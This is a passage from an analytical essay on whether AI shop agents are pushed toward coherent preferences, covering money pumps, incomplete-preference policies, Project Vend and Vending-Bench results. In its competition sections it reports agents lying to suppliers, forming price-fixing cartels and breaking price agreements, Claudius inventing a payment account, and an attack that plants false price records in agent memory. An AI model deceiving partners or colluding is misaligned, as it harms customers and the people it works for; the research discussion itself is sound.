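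Even on Gustafsson's view, an agent may follow the policy as a habit. He holds that when the broker offers the crisps back, neither accepting nor refusing is irrational, so an agent that always refuses makes no mistake at that point. He says the Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only if someone turns it into a requirement. He would still criticise the earlier swap, even if the agent were certain that it would later keep the fruit. This criticism is the least convincing part of his case, because an agent that knows it will keep the fruit is in effect choosing between crisps and fruit, and it has no preference between them.

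However, real agents won't necessarily adopt the policy. Language models learn from a great deal of text that advises people to ignore sunk costs. A model that writes out its reasoning could well conclude that the crisps are gone, that it has no objection to A−, and that it may as well accept. Gustafsson's point about alternatives is also somewhat plausible as a prediction. A loss to the broker gives an agent or its developer a reason to change something, but completing the preferences would work as well as keeping a list. The pump alone therefore neither supports nor refutes step 4. Much depends on which remedy is easier to adopt, and on whether capable systems will avoid exploitation at all, which Bales has examined and the next section discusses.

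### Whether the gaps survive

If the agent swaps crisps (A) for fruit (B) and then refuses A−, its choices show only that it doesn't prefer A or A− to B, though an observer might conclude that it prefers fruit. With an empty list of refusals, it might well have kept the crisps. But as the list grows, past choices determine more of the later ones. An agent that has already met most of the offers it will ever get could be hard to tell apart from one with complete preferences.

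Gambles can distinguish an agent that follows this policy from one that truly prefers the fruit to A−, which would take any chance to make the fruit more likely. Suppose the agent has given up A for a ticket, and the ticket turns out to be a choice between two lotteries. One gives a 90% chance of A− and a 10% chance of B, and the other reverses these chances. The policy forbids the lottery that favours A− only if the agent ranks that lottery below A. The agent won't rank it below A if, on some reasonable weighting of its two goals, the fruit is worth over $9 more than the crisps, because a tenth of that difference outweighs a 90% chance of losing a dollar. It may therefore pick this lottery, and nine times in ten it will have the crisps back and be a dollar poorer. To prevent this, the agent would have to judge gambles by their possible outcomes, and it would then behave more like an agent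 that prefers fruit.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a more general rule, in which the agent chooses between whole plans that specify what to do in every possible situation. The agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any that it ranks equal to a plan it has set aside. It picks freely from the rest, except that it avoids plans that were already worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this agent avoids both the pumps that its preferences would force on it and those that they would allow, and extends the result to cases where the agent is uncertain what will happen. The proofs assume that no chain of preferences containing a strict preference leads back to its starting point, so they cover the crisps and the fruit, but not the cola suppliers.

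He also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. In his example, a mule is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but at the start it could have gone either way. He thinks this initial freedom reflects the gap in the mule's preferences, and that later predictability doesn't remove the gap.

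Offers that the agent never imagined are more difficult, and Petersen accepts that they can fill in some gaps in its preferences. But he says that if the options fall into separate groups, where the agent can compare everything within a group and nothing across groups, the choice between the best members of the groups stays open however many offers arrive. The snack contracts don't meet this condition, because the agent can compare crisps at $100 off with both the fruit and full-price crisps, but can't compare full-price crisps with the fruit. The condition also fails for any other gap that a large enough discount would close. The guarantee for such gaps is weaker: the choice between options the agent can't compare stays open as long as none of them is worse than some other option.

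The researcher John Wentworth objected, in a comment on Petersen's post, that this removes the problem only by definition. The agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so in his view the trammelling still happens, but all at once. He was thinking of Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist being shut down, which depends on how the agent actually behaves.

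A broker can't pump an agent that sticks to an undominated plan, so it makes little difference to exploitation which of them is right about a single run. It matters more when there are several runs. One session may settle on crisps and another on fruit, and if they share a budget but not a record of past choices, a broker can profit by trading between them.

### Committees and contracts

A preferential gap can also arise inside a group. Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes systems that have a real preference for staying in their current state. For example, a committee might swap one pizza for another only if every member agrees. It may refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy and also refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom. No ranking of toppings explains both refusals, because the committee's choice depends on what it already has. The committee never makes the opening swap in the crisps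 pump, so it is safe from that pump without a list.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that a committee like this is missing out on gains, and that it can collect them by completing its preferences. The two members, John and David, value three of the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
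| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With both vetoes, John's average value is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they sign a contract to give up these vetoes, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

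The plain contract doesn't always work. Suppose the offer of pepperoni for anchovy comes up three times as often as the other. David's average would then fall from 2.5 to 2.25, and he wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one third, the committee ends up with anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni takes the place of mushroom. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and David's from 2.5 to 2.75. They conclude that a system with gaps like these has an incentive to keep making such contracts until a single utility function describes its choices.

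They present this as a sketch and list several weak points. The members must agree about which offers are likely and how to divide the gains. In the simplest version, they also have to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A deeper difficulty is that the sketch compares the contract with a committee that refuses every swap it can't agree on. An agent that follows Petersen's rule and expects the same offers would reject the plan of always refusing, because accepting some of the swaps is better for both of its goals. It gets the same gain by planning the trades together, without having to settle how it ranks anchovy and pepperoni in situations the plan doesn't cover.

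### The log of declined options

To follow Thornley's policy, a shop agent made up of many sessions and helper agents needs a written log of the options it has turned down. Ordinary business records aren't enough, because they cover what the shop bought and paid but rarely the deals it passed up. Each entry has to include what the agent could have had and on what terms, for instance "crisps contract, no fee, given up for the fruit contract on 3 May."

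Every helper that can commit the shop to a trade has to check the log just before the trade is final. If one helper gives up the crisps at ten o'clock, another working from a copy made at nine can buy them back for a dollar without breaking any rule it can check, because its copy doesn't include the first trade. The helpers also have to apply the same preferences, because the log lists options but doesn't record which of them are worse than a new offer. When the new offer is the same contract with a fee, the software can settle this by arithmetic. Other comparisons depend on the model's judgement. Ford and colleagues found that models valued the same hotel room differently depending on how the question was asked, so two helpers could read the same entry and disagree about whether it rules out an offer.

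The log doesn't have to grow forever, because the software can delete any refused option that is worse than another refused option in the log. If the log contains both the crisps for free and the crisps for a dollar, the software can delete the crisps for a dollar, since anything worse than that is also worse than the free crisps. But a model asked to summarize a month of notes will probably keep what the shop owns and drop what it once declined, because the declined options look irrelevant to anyone who doesn't know the policy.

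Suppose this happens overnight. On Monday a helper swaps the crisps for the fruit and logs the crisps. The nightly summary reads "We hold the fruit contract; supplier reliable." On Tuesday the broker offers the crisps for a dollar. The helper has no preference between the two contracts and finds nothing in the log against the offer, so it accepts. On Wednesday the broker offers the fruit again for free, and that night another summary removes the new log entry. If the helpers accept every time, the shop loses a dollar every two days, or about $15 a month. The growing loss doesn't give them a reason to refuse, because the money is gone whichever contract they choose next. A summary that kept the swap but not its terms would be nearly as bad, since the helper couldn't tell whether the crisps had ever been free.

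Keeping every entry can also make an agent refuse purchases it should make. In March the shop turns down cola at $40 a case because its shelves are full. By June the shelves are empty and the best price is $45. This is worse than the March offer, so an agent that applied the policy literally would refuse to buy cola and disappoint its customers. The earlier guarantee doesn't help, because it assumed that the agent's holdings change only when it trades, and here the customers have drunk the stock. The agent could not have known in March what cola would cost in June, so Thornley's assumption of foresight fails too.

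The agent could fix this by letting entries expire or tying them to the circumstances of the refusal. But a broker who learns that entries last thirty days can wait until the thirty-first day and then sell the crisps back. Most shops would accept losing a dollar each time rather than go without cola. An agent with complete preferences would avoid this trade-off because it doesn't need the log, but it would have to decide how many dollars of profit a satisfied request is worth, which its instructions left open.

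### Who decides where the agent ends up

Even when an agent has a perfect log, whoever makes the offers has considerable influence over the outcome. Suppose the shop's agent starts with a contract for stale biscuits, which it ranks below both the crisps and the fruit. It has no preference between the crisps and the fruit, and in such cases it keeps what it has. If the broker offers the crisps first, the agent accepts them and then declines the fruit. If the broker offers the fruit first, the agent ends up with the fruit. The policy permits both results, and by its own preferences the agent has lost nothing in either case.

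A different habit wouldn't remove this influence. If the agent accepted every offer it had no objection to, the last offer would decide the outcome instead of the first. If it chose at random, the broker could keep offering free swaps until the agent held the contract the broker wanted. The log wouldn't prevent this, because an agent that gives up the crisps and later gets them back at no charge is no worse off than before.

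An agent with a complete ranking is harder to steer. If it valued the crisps at $60 overall and the fruit at $55, it would end up with the crisps in either order, as long as it got both offers. A broker paid a commission by the fruit wholesaler would have to withhold the crisps or improve the fruit, whereas with an agent that has a gap in its ranking, he only has to mention the fruit first. The shop's owner may care about this even though no money pump has occurred, particularly if the owner has a view about profit and staff requests that the instructions didn't state.

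## Whether losses to rivals and trading partners push agents toward coherence

An agent can lose money to a broker for months without changing. Step 3 of the argument requires something to respond to the losses, and step 4 requires the response to make the agent's preferences and beliefs fit together. Competition might meet both requirements. A shop that keeps losing money to brokers, customers or rival shops has to improve or close, and the agents still in business after a few years might be the coherent ones.

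### Four conditions

Competition has this effect only if four conditions hold.

1. The losses recur. A single bad trade is usually cheaper to accept than to investigate.
2. Someone traces the losses to inconsistency, and not to a bad supplier or a cold week.
3. The losses have some way of changing the system.
4. Coherence is the cheapest repair.

After a loss, the agent can write a warning in its notes, the developer can alter the model or the software, or the owner can replace the agent with a rival's. Replacement works even if nobody finds the cause of the loss, because the owner only needs to see that another agent earns more. But the owner then chooses by total profit, so an agent that loses $5 a week to money pumps and earns an extra $50 by haggling well will beat a coherent agent that haggles badly.

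### What each repair costs

The cola agent from the first section pays $3 each time a broker takes it around its circle of three suppliers. Suppose this happens twice a week, so the shop loses $6. Over T weeks, a repair costs:

Total = F + T × (c + r)

F is the cost of setting up the repair, c is its weekly running cost, including any good trades it blocks, and r is the weekly loss that remains. The table uses invented figures and covers 50 weeks.

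| Repair | Set-up | Weekly cost | Weekly loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $6 | $300 |
| Block this broker | $5 | $0 | $3 | $155 |
| Limit swap fees to $3 a week | $10 | $1 | $3 | $210 |
| Allow one swap per contract | $20 | $0.50 | $0 | $45 |
| Have an employee approve every swap | $0 | $10 | $0 | $500 |
| Put a fixed price on each day of waiting | $15 | $0 | $0 | $15 |
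| Retrain the model to be consistent about everything | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $5,000 |

Blocking the broker guards against only one trick, and its figure in the table is based on other brokers finding the same trick half the time. The fee limit allows the broker only one circle of swaps a week. When the agent is limited to one swap per contract, it pays $1 to move from supplier A to supplier C, which it prefers even after the fee, and stops there. The approval figure is based on ten requests a week, each taking $1 of an employee's time.

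The easiest repair makes the agent coherent only in its choice of supplier. If it counts each day of waiting as a $4 cost, supplier A costs $54 in total, B costs $53 and C costs $52, and no broker can lead it from one supplier to the next and back to the first. This repair is easy because the inconsistency comes entirely from one written rule, the $8 threshold. The inconsistent hotel prices that Ford and colleagues collected don't come from such a rule, so a developer might have to retrain the model to remove the inconsistency.

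If each weakness needs its own $45 patch, retraining becomes cheaper once the agent has 112 separate weaknesses. But a limit of one swap per contract stops every pump that depends on swapping the same contract repeatedly, so the cost of patches can grow much more slowly than the number of weaknesses. That limit would not, however, protect the agent from a set of bets at mismatched prices.

Human approval makes more sense for rare, large trades, where a dollar of someone's time might prevent a $2,000 mistake. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recommends that humans review price changes, claims made to suppliers, refund denials and contract language above set levels of risk or value. It adds that giving an agent a way to contact management is not oversight if using it can't change the outcome.

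### Why Bales expects some exploitability to remain

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) is the most detailed criticism of the idea that pressure will make AI coherent. It addresses the claim that systems at least roughly as capable as people will act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Bales divides the argument for this claim into three premises and rejects all of them.

The first, which he calls Exploitability, holds that an agent can be led to a guaranteed loss if it violates any of the four conditions on preferences: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Bales thinks this claim is unsupported for continuity. Suppose a shop agent will pay a penny to avoid any risk of poisoning a customer, however small. This may be a strange way to spend money, but each penny buys the agent some safety, so it has no guaranteed loss.

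It isn't obvious that a swindler could profit from such an agent either. Someone might ask it for £100 in return for a tiny chance of an infinite benefit. Since the swindler is probably lying, the agent would have to consider whether spending the £100 another way would give it a better chance of that benefit. Bales notes that the argument could do without continuity, since some mathematical models of choice don't assume it. But these models may put too few limits on what an agent will do.

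His second premise, Avoidance, concerns competition. It holds that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Developers put enormous effort into making systems capable, companies keep only the best systems, and AI increasingly helps with the work. If exploitability makes a system less capable, this effort should remove it.

Bales replies that company boards have long faced commercial pressure and often still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences (Condorcet's paradox). Presumably these circles do companies little harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He also cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory. A more intelligent agent can have more detailed preferences, which can conflict in more ways. He offers both points only as suggestive. The comparison with boards seems the weaker one, because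 shareholders and directors would have to give up power to change how a board votes, whereas a developer can quickly change an agent's rules.

His reply mainly weighs drawbacks against benefits. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the right goods, so an agent can be exploitable in many ways that will never lead to a loss. Coherence also gives no protection against fraud, threats or trading on better information, so someone determined to take an agent's money can switch to one of these methods.

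However, effort spent making an agent consistent could instead go into teaching it about financial markets. Calculating expected utility exactly also becomes intractable when an agent describes possible situations in fine detail, and even good approximations use computing power.

Bales's third drawback arises when an AI system shapes its own successor. A coherent successor to the cola agent would have to lack one of its circular preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C. The original agent prefers C, so it regards that payment as worse than useless and has a reason not to make its successor coherent. A human developer does not have these circular preferences, so this drawback applies only when the agent itself controls the change.

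Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still claims that pressure will move advanced systems closer to unexploitable behaviour, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. The table of repairs fits this claim, because a shop can easily be consistent about its cola suppliers but would struggle to be consistent about everything.

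The last premise Bales considers, Informativeness, is that knowing a system maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He argues that this knowledge alone doesn't help them. Even the cola agent's three swaps fit a utility function if the agent values C most at the first offer, B most at the second and A most at the third. People therefore need some independent knowledge of what an agent values to predict what it will do.

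### The case for a force toward coherence

AI Impacts agrees that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that this matters less once we consider the preferences an agent starts with. In its example, an agent is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls each. If the agent becomes coherent, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start preferring a particular sequence of purchases. The fixed price for a day of waiting repairs the cola agent's preferences in a similar way. The agent still cares about money and speed, but the two no longer conflict.

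AI Impacts also points out that incoherence is wasteful even when nobody is exploiting it. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different views will spend much of its effort starting and cancelling projects. Likewise, a shop agent that orders fruit one week and returns it for crisps the next will keep paying restocking fees. Such waste recurs in ordinary business, so it meets the first condition better than money pumps do. Bales accepts that an agent can suffer such losses without an exploiter. But he thinks they justify protection only against the kinds of exploitability likely to arise naturally, whereas an adversary could target any kind.

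A loss does not clearly give an incoherent agent a reason to become coherent, as opposed to changing in some other way. Suppose an agent considers a case of cola exactly as good as $45 when asked one question and exactly as good as $40 when asked another. It buys a case for $45 and sells it for $40. Both trades were fair by its own preferences, so those preferences imply that losing $5 makes no difference to it. Repeating the trades implies the same about any sum of money. Such preferences can justify becoming more coherent, becoming less coherent or staying the same.

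The agent can avoid this conclusion by comparing its position before and after. It has the same stock and $5 less, and it prefers more money to less. Memory helps because the agent needs to see both balances. But the agent learns from the comparison only that it should have done something differently. It could stop trading cola, or stop dealing with that broker, without ever settling on a single value for a case.

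The other two channels don't depend on what the agent concludes. If the balance keeps falling, the owner may close the shop whether or not the agent objects to losing money. A developer can also intervene, although AI Impacts doubts that developers have a separate motive to make an agent coherent. Developers want the agent's preferences to match their own, which would make it coherent to the extent that their preferences are. An agent that consistently put pleasing customers above profit would be coherent, but its developers might still want to change it.

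### How real shop agents lose money

The fullest public record of an AI shop's losses comes from Project Vend, in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices to eager customers without doing any research. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It missed easy profits too. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

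These cases show how hard it is to meet the second condition. When Claudius sold a cube for less than it paid, it may have been inconsistent about what the cube was worth, or it may not have known the cost when it quoted the price. It also agreed to abolish its discounts and then brought them back, which could mean that its preferences shifted or that it steadily preferred to agree with whoever was talking to it.

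For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole sale price. Restricting one kind of giveaway left others open, as often happens with rules against a single trick. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

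Claudius also accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on the manager's name, it believed an employee who said that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After a suggestion to change the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to take control back. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested the shop. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent received $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live betta fish, and ended in financial ruin.

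Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where customers could also message the agents on Slack. These customers were unusually keen to test the agents. Ordinary shoppers might put less pressure on an agent, and professional fraudsters would put more.

### Losing a negotiation without noticing

An agent can also lose money by bargaining badly. Anthropic ran four versions of Project Deal, the office market for used belongings, at once for the same 69 employees. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

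Across the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are sizeable. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

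The people with the weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. An owner who can't see that an agent is losing money has little reason to replace it. A company that handles thousands of deals would have better data than people who sold a few things in a week, but it would still have to compare its agent with another one on similar deals.

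Losses from incoherence could be smaller or larger than the gap between Opus and Haiku. At the rates found in the stock experiments, a bettor staking $20, roughly the average price in Project Deal, could guarantee a profit of about 4 cents against GPT-OSS-120B and almost $4 against Mistral Small 3.2. But someone has to work out the model's prices and place the right bets to collect that money, whereas a weak negotiator can lose money in any ordinary deal.

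### Competition between agents

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated business. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

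A model with an eighth of the attainable balance could gain a lot from better prices, suppliers and stock. Perfect coherence would provide only part of that gain, perhaps a small part. The score doesn't show how much, because it combines every kind of mistake into one number.

In another version of the test, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

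Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin to undercut both rivals. If they lost sales, their mistake was trusting Sol's promise. A perfectly coherent agent could have made the same agreement if it thought Sol would probably keep its word. To do better next time, the rivals would need a more accurate view of Sol, which they could get without becoming more consistent. Sol still didn't win the contest, as Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182.

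Other tactics also depended on information and bargaining power. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Bales expects exploiters to use these methods when money pumps aren't available, but the agents here used them as a first resort. This kind of competition rewards an agent for lying well and for checking what others tell it. It may also reward coherence, but less directly.

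The losses can be sorted by cause:

| Cause | Examples | Would consistent preferences have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference cycle | None in the published accounts of Project Vend | Yes |
| Believing a false claim | The vote for "Big Dawg"; Sol's price agreement | No |
| Being too generous | Discount codes, free items, unnecessary refunds | Only if the agent also put profit first |
| Poor bookkeeping | Cubes priced below cost; the made-up payment account; the Stockholm café's ten deliveries | No |

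The empty entry for cycles is weak evidence that agents don't have them, because nobody seems to have looked for cycles in the shop's records. Employees who wanted free goods didn't need a money pump, since they could often get them just by asking. Cycles might become worth exploiting once agents stop falling for simpler tricks, and the remaining losses would then be easier to trace.

### Whether memory helped

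Claudius's own notes did little to improve its prices and didn't stop it from bringing back the discounts. Anthropic described learning and memory as substantial challenges in the first phase.

In the second phase, the software kept more of the records. Claudius could see what each item had cost, look up customers and suppliers in a database, set reminders and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic considers the requirement to check prices and delivery times one of the most effective changes and compares such procedures to institutional memory. Claudius quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

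Memory seems to have helped most when it gave the agent a particular fact just as the agent needed it. The checks probably also made Claudius somewhat more coherent, because two sessions that look up the same cost are likely to quote similar prices. This is the limited kind of improvement that Bales expects, and it occurred in a situation that came up constantly. The improvement came through the developers, who were trying to stop the losses and had no particular interest in coherence.

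The experiment can't separate the effect of better records from the effects of newer models and better instructions, which were introduced around the same time. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals. A controlled test would give the same model the same customers, with automatic records in one shop and only its own notes in another. It would measure price consistency as well as profit, since profit could rise without any change in consistency.

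Keeping more notes does not always help an agent. Claudius and its manager sometimes chatted through the night, and one conversation turned into a celebration of "eternal transcendence". At the end, Claudius listed 27 notes about the journey among its achievements. Notes like these would not help if they came up in a search for the price of cola, and they could distract the agent.

### False records in memory

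Persistent memory also gives outsiders something to tamper with. Suppose someone inserts a false entry into the shop's records that puts the normal wholesale price of cola at $60 a case, when it is really $40. A supplier then offers cola at $55. The agent checks its records, concludes that it is saving $5 a case, and overpays by $15. Its preferences and beliefs are consistent, yet it would accept the same offer every week and consider each purchase a bargain.

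Someone deceiving a stateless agent has to repeat the lie in every session, but telling it once may be enough if the agent has persistent memory. If several helper agents use the same records, all of them may act on the false price, including helpers that never dealt with the person who supplied it. A policy of remembering declined options is vulnerable to the same attack. A false entry saying that the shop once turned down cola at $30 would lead the agent to refuse every genuine offer.

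Claudius recorded a meeting with security staff that never happened, which shows that an agent can create false records without an attacker. An agent that trusts its notes completely cannot recover from such an entry on its own. Storing the source of each statement helps, as does keeping customers' claims separate from facts that the shop's own systems have confirmed. The software can also restrict who may change important records and require a fresh price check before a large purchase.

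Making an agent coherent does none of this. It might increase the damage, because an inconsistent agent may ignore the false price in some sessions, while a coherent one will apply it to every decision it affects. Coherence can expose a false record only if the record conflicts with something else the agent accepts as true, such as a recent invoice for $40. The agent then knows one of the two is wrong, but it still has to find out which.

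## Whether training on long tasks pushes agents toward coherence

An owner can respond to an agent's losses by limiting swaps or blocking a broker, without changing the model. Training changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later session, even when the agent has no notes to read. Training is the other candidate for step 3 of the argument, the claim that something responds to an agent's losses. Whether it also supports step 4, the claim that the response unifies preferences and beliefs, depends on what the developer rewards and over how long a period.

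### Reward at the end of a task

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. The software scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose the task is to run the shop for a simulated week, the score is the week's profit, and a simulated broker offers the three cola swaps. In three of four attempts, the agent ignores the broker and makes $20. In the fourth, it accepts all three swaps and makes $17. The average is $19.25. The fourth attempt scores $2.25 below that, so training makes those swaps less likely. It also makes everything else the agent did that week less likely, and the harmless choices regain their earlier likelihood only over many more attempts.

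This avoids two obstacles from the previous section, since nobody has to discover the circle and the agent doesn't have to regard the loss as bad by its own preferences. But a small loss is hard to detect. If weekly profits vary with a standard deviation of $50 for other reasons, it takes about 2,200 attempts with the loss and 2,200 without it before a $3 difference is twice its standard error. A $100 loss would be clear after a handful of each.

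The score also doesn't favour one repair over another. Limiting the agent to one swap per contract would stop the broker's circle of trades, and so would setting a fixed price for each day of waiting, but only the fixed price makes the agent's preferences consistent. If simulated brokers tried hundreds of different tricks, one general repair might be easier to learn than a separate one for each trick, but that depends on how the model generalises.

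A better argument for expecting coherence relies on the reward rather than on a broker. A reward gives every outcome a single number, so an agent that maximised its expected reward would meet all of Gustafsson's conditions in those tasks, with the reward as its utility function. Training could therefore close the gap between the crisps and the fruit. If the reward is profit, the agent will learn to take the crisps, which earn more, even if the owner also wanted it to stock what the staff ask for. But real training stops well short of maximising expected reward. And a developer who rewards a model for pleasing people in one kind of task and for making money in another gives it two sets of numbers that may not agree.

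### Two tasks with separate rewards

Suppose the shop has a spare fruit contract on Monday, and a broker offers $50 for it. On Tuesday the shop needs a fruit contract to fill orders worth $70, and the broker offers one for $60.

A developer trains the model on these two days as separate tasks. Monday's task ends that night, when an unsold contract counts for nothing, so selling earns a reward of 50 and keeping earns 0. Tuesday's task always starts without a contract, so buying one earns 70 − 60 = 10 and declining earns 0. Training therefore strengthens selling on Monday and buying on Tuesday. An agent that does both in a real shop ends up with $60, when it could have kept the contract and made $70. More training of the same kind won't help, because the agent already earns the highest possible reward in each task.

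Now suppose one task covers both days, the stock carries over, and the reward is the money in the till on Tuesday night. Selling the contract and buying it back earns 60, while keeping it earns 70, so training favours keeping it. The Tuesday session needs a note or a stock record showing that the agent has the contract.

Memory without the joint reward wouldn't be enough. If Monday's session leaves a note but the developer still scores that session only on Monday's takings, selling the contract still earns it $50. Tuesday's session can read that the contract is gone, but it can't buy the contract back for less than $60.

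The developer could also score answers in pairs, without giving the model memory. The developer would ask the model in one session for the lowest price at which it would sell a contract, and in another for the highest price at which it would buy the same contract. The software would penalise the model whenever the buying price was higher than the selling price. Both sessions would have to describe the same shop on the same day, since a contract's value can change from one day to the next.

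### Agreement through the facts

Training that rewards each answer separately can still make the answers consistent if they all depend on the same facts. In Goldstein's casino, the model quoted 30% for A, when the weighted average of its hypotheses was 21%. Suppose training penalises each forecast by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. For A, the expected penalty is about 0.174 if the model says 30% and 0.166, the minimum, if it says 21%. The best answers for B and for "A or B" are also their weighted averages, so with enough training the three answers would become consistent even though no score compared them. The incentive is weak, since correcting A lowers the expected penalty by only 0.008.

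In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, on about 52,000 forecasting questions that other models had written from news articles. They added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On the news questions, the model gave a short answer and its estimate q of the probability that the answer was right. A right answer scored 2 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scored −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q = p, so the model did best by stating its confidence accurately.

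Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on Paleka and colleagues' sets of logically related yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. The scores below measure the guaranteed improvement someone could make to the forecasts just by exploiting their inconsistencies, so lower is better.

| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of one question | 0.030 | 0.020 |
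| A claim and a consequence of it | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two claims and "both are true" | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Average of ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The average fell by about 15%. The paper's main text gives an improvement of 44%, which its detailed results don't support. Consistency between a claim and its negation got worse, although that is about the simplest relation there is. One possible reason is that only about 4% of the training questions were yes-or-no questions. The rest asked for a short answer in the model's own words, most often a person or a place.

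So rewards for accuracy can reduce exploitability as a side effect, but in this experiment the reduction was modest and uneven. The questions were also single forecasts, so this is evidence about rewards in general, not about long tasks. The results depended heavily on the choice of reward. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the model's probabilities became worse than if it had always reported zero confidence. When they rewarded only the probability score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Such a model would be hard for a bettor to exploit, but its forecasts would not be useful.

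### Reasoning before a choice

Models also come closer to meeting the conditions of expected utility theory when they write out their reasoning. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with and without written reasoning.

To test completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders and counted a change of answer as a failure. To test transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death. The continuity test offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rose in steps of five percentage points, the model was supposed to switch to the gamble once and not switch back. To test independence, the researchers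 mixed the same third gamble into two others and checked whether the model's preference between the two stayed the same.

Reasoning raised compliance across model families and sizes. But the prompts in the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its money, so those two tests mostly measure whether it can work out which option pays more. That ability is useful in a shop agent with one clear goal, but testing it tells us less about an agent with two goals and no rate for trading them off, such as the one choosing between crisps and fruit. The comparison also measures the effect of reasoning at the time of the choice, and doesn't isolate the effect of the training that taught the model to reason.

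A broker could exploit one of the remaining failures. Qwen3-4B, the model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely, named lower prices when selling an object than when buying it. People usually do the opposite. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. An agent that will sell a mug for $4 and buy it back for $5 loses a dollar each time, and a developer who scored the two prices separately might never notice. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to quote fair prices instead of prices that favor themselves.

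### Utility functions in larger models

The best-known evidence for growing coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then had 23 models choose between pairs of them, and fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average:

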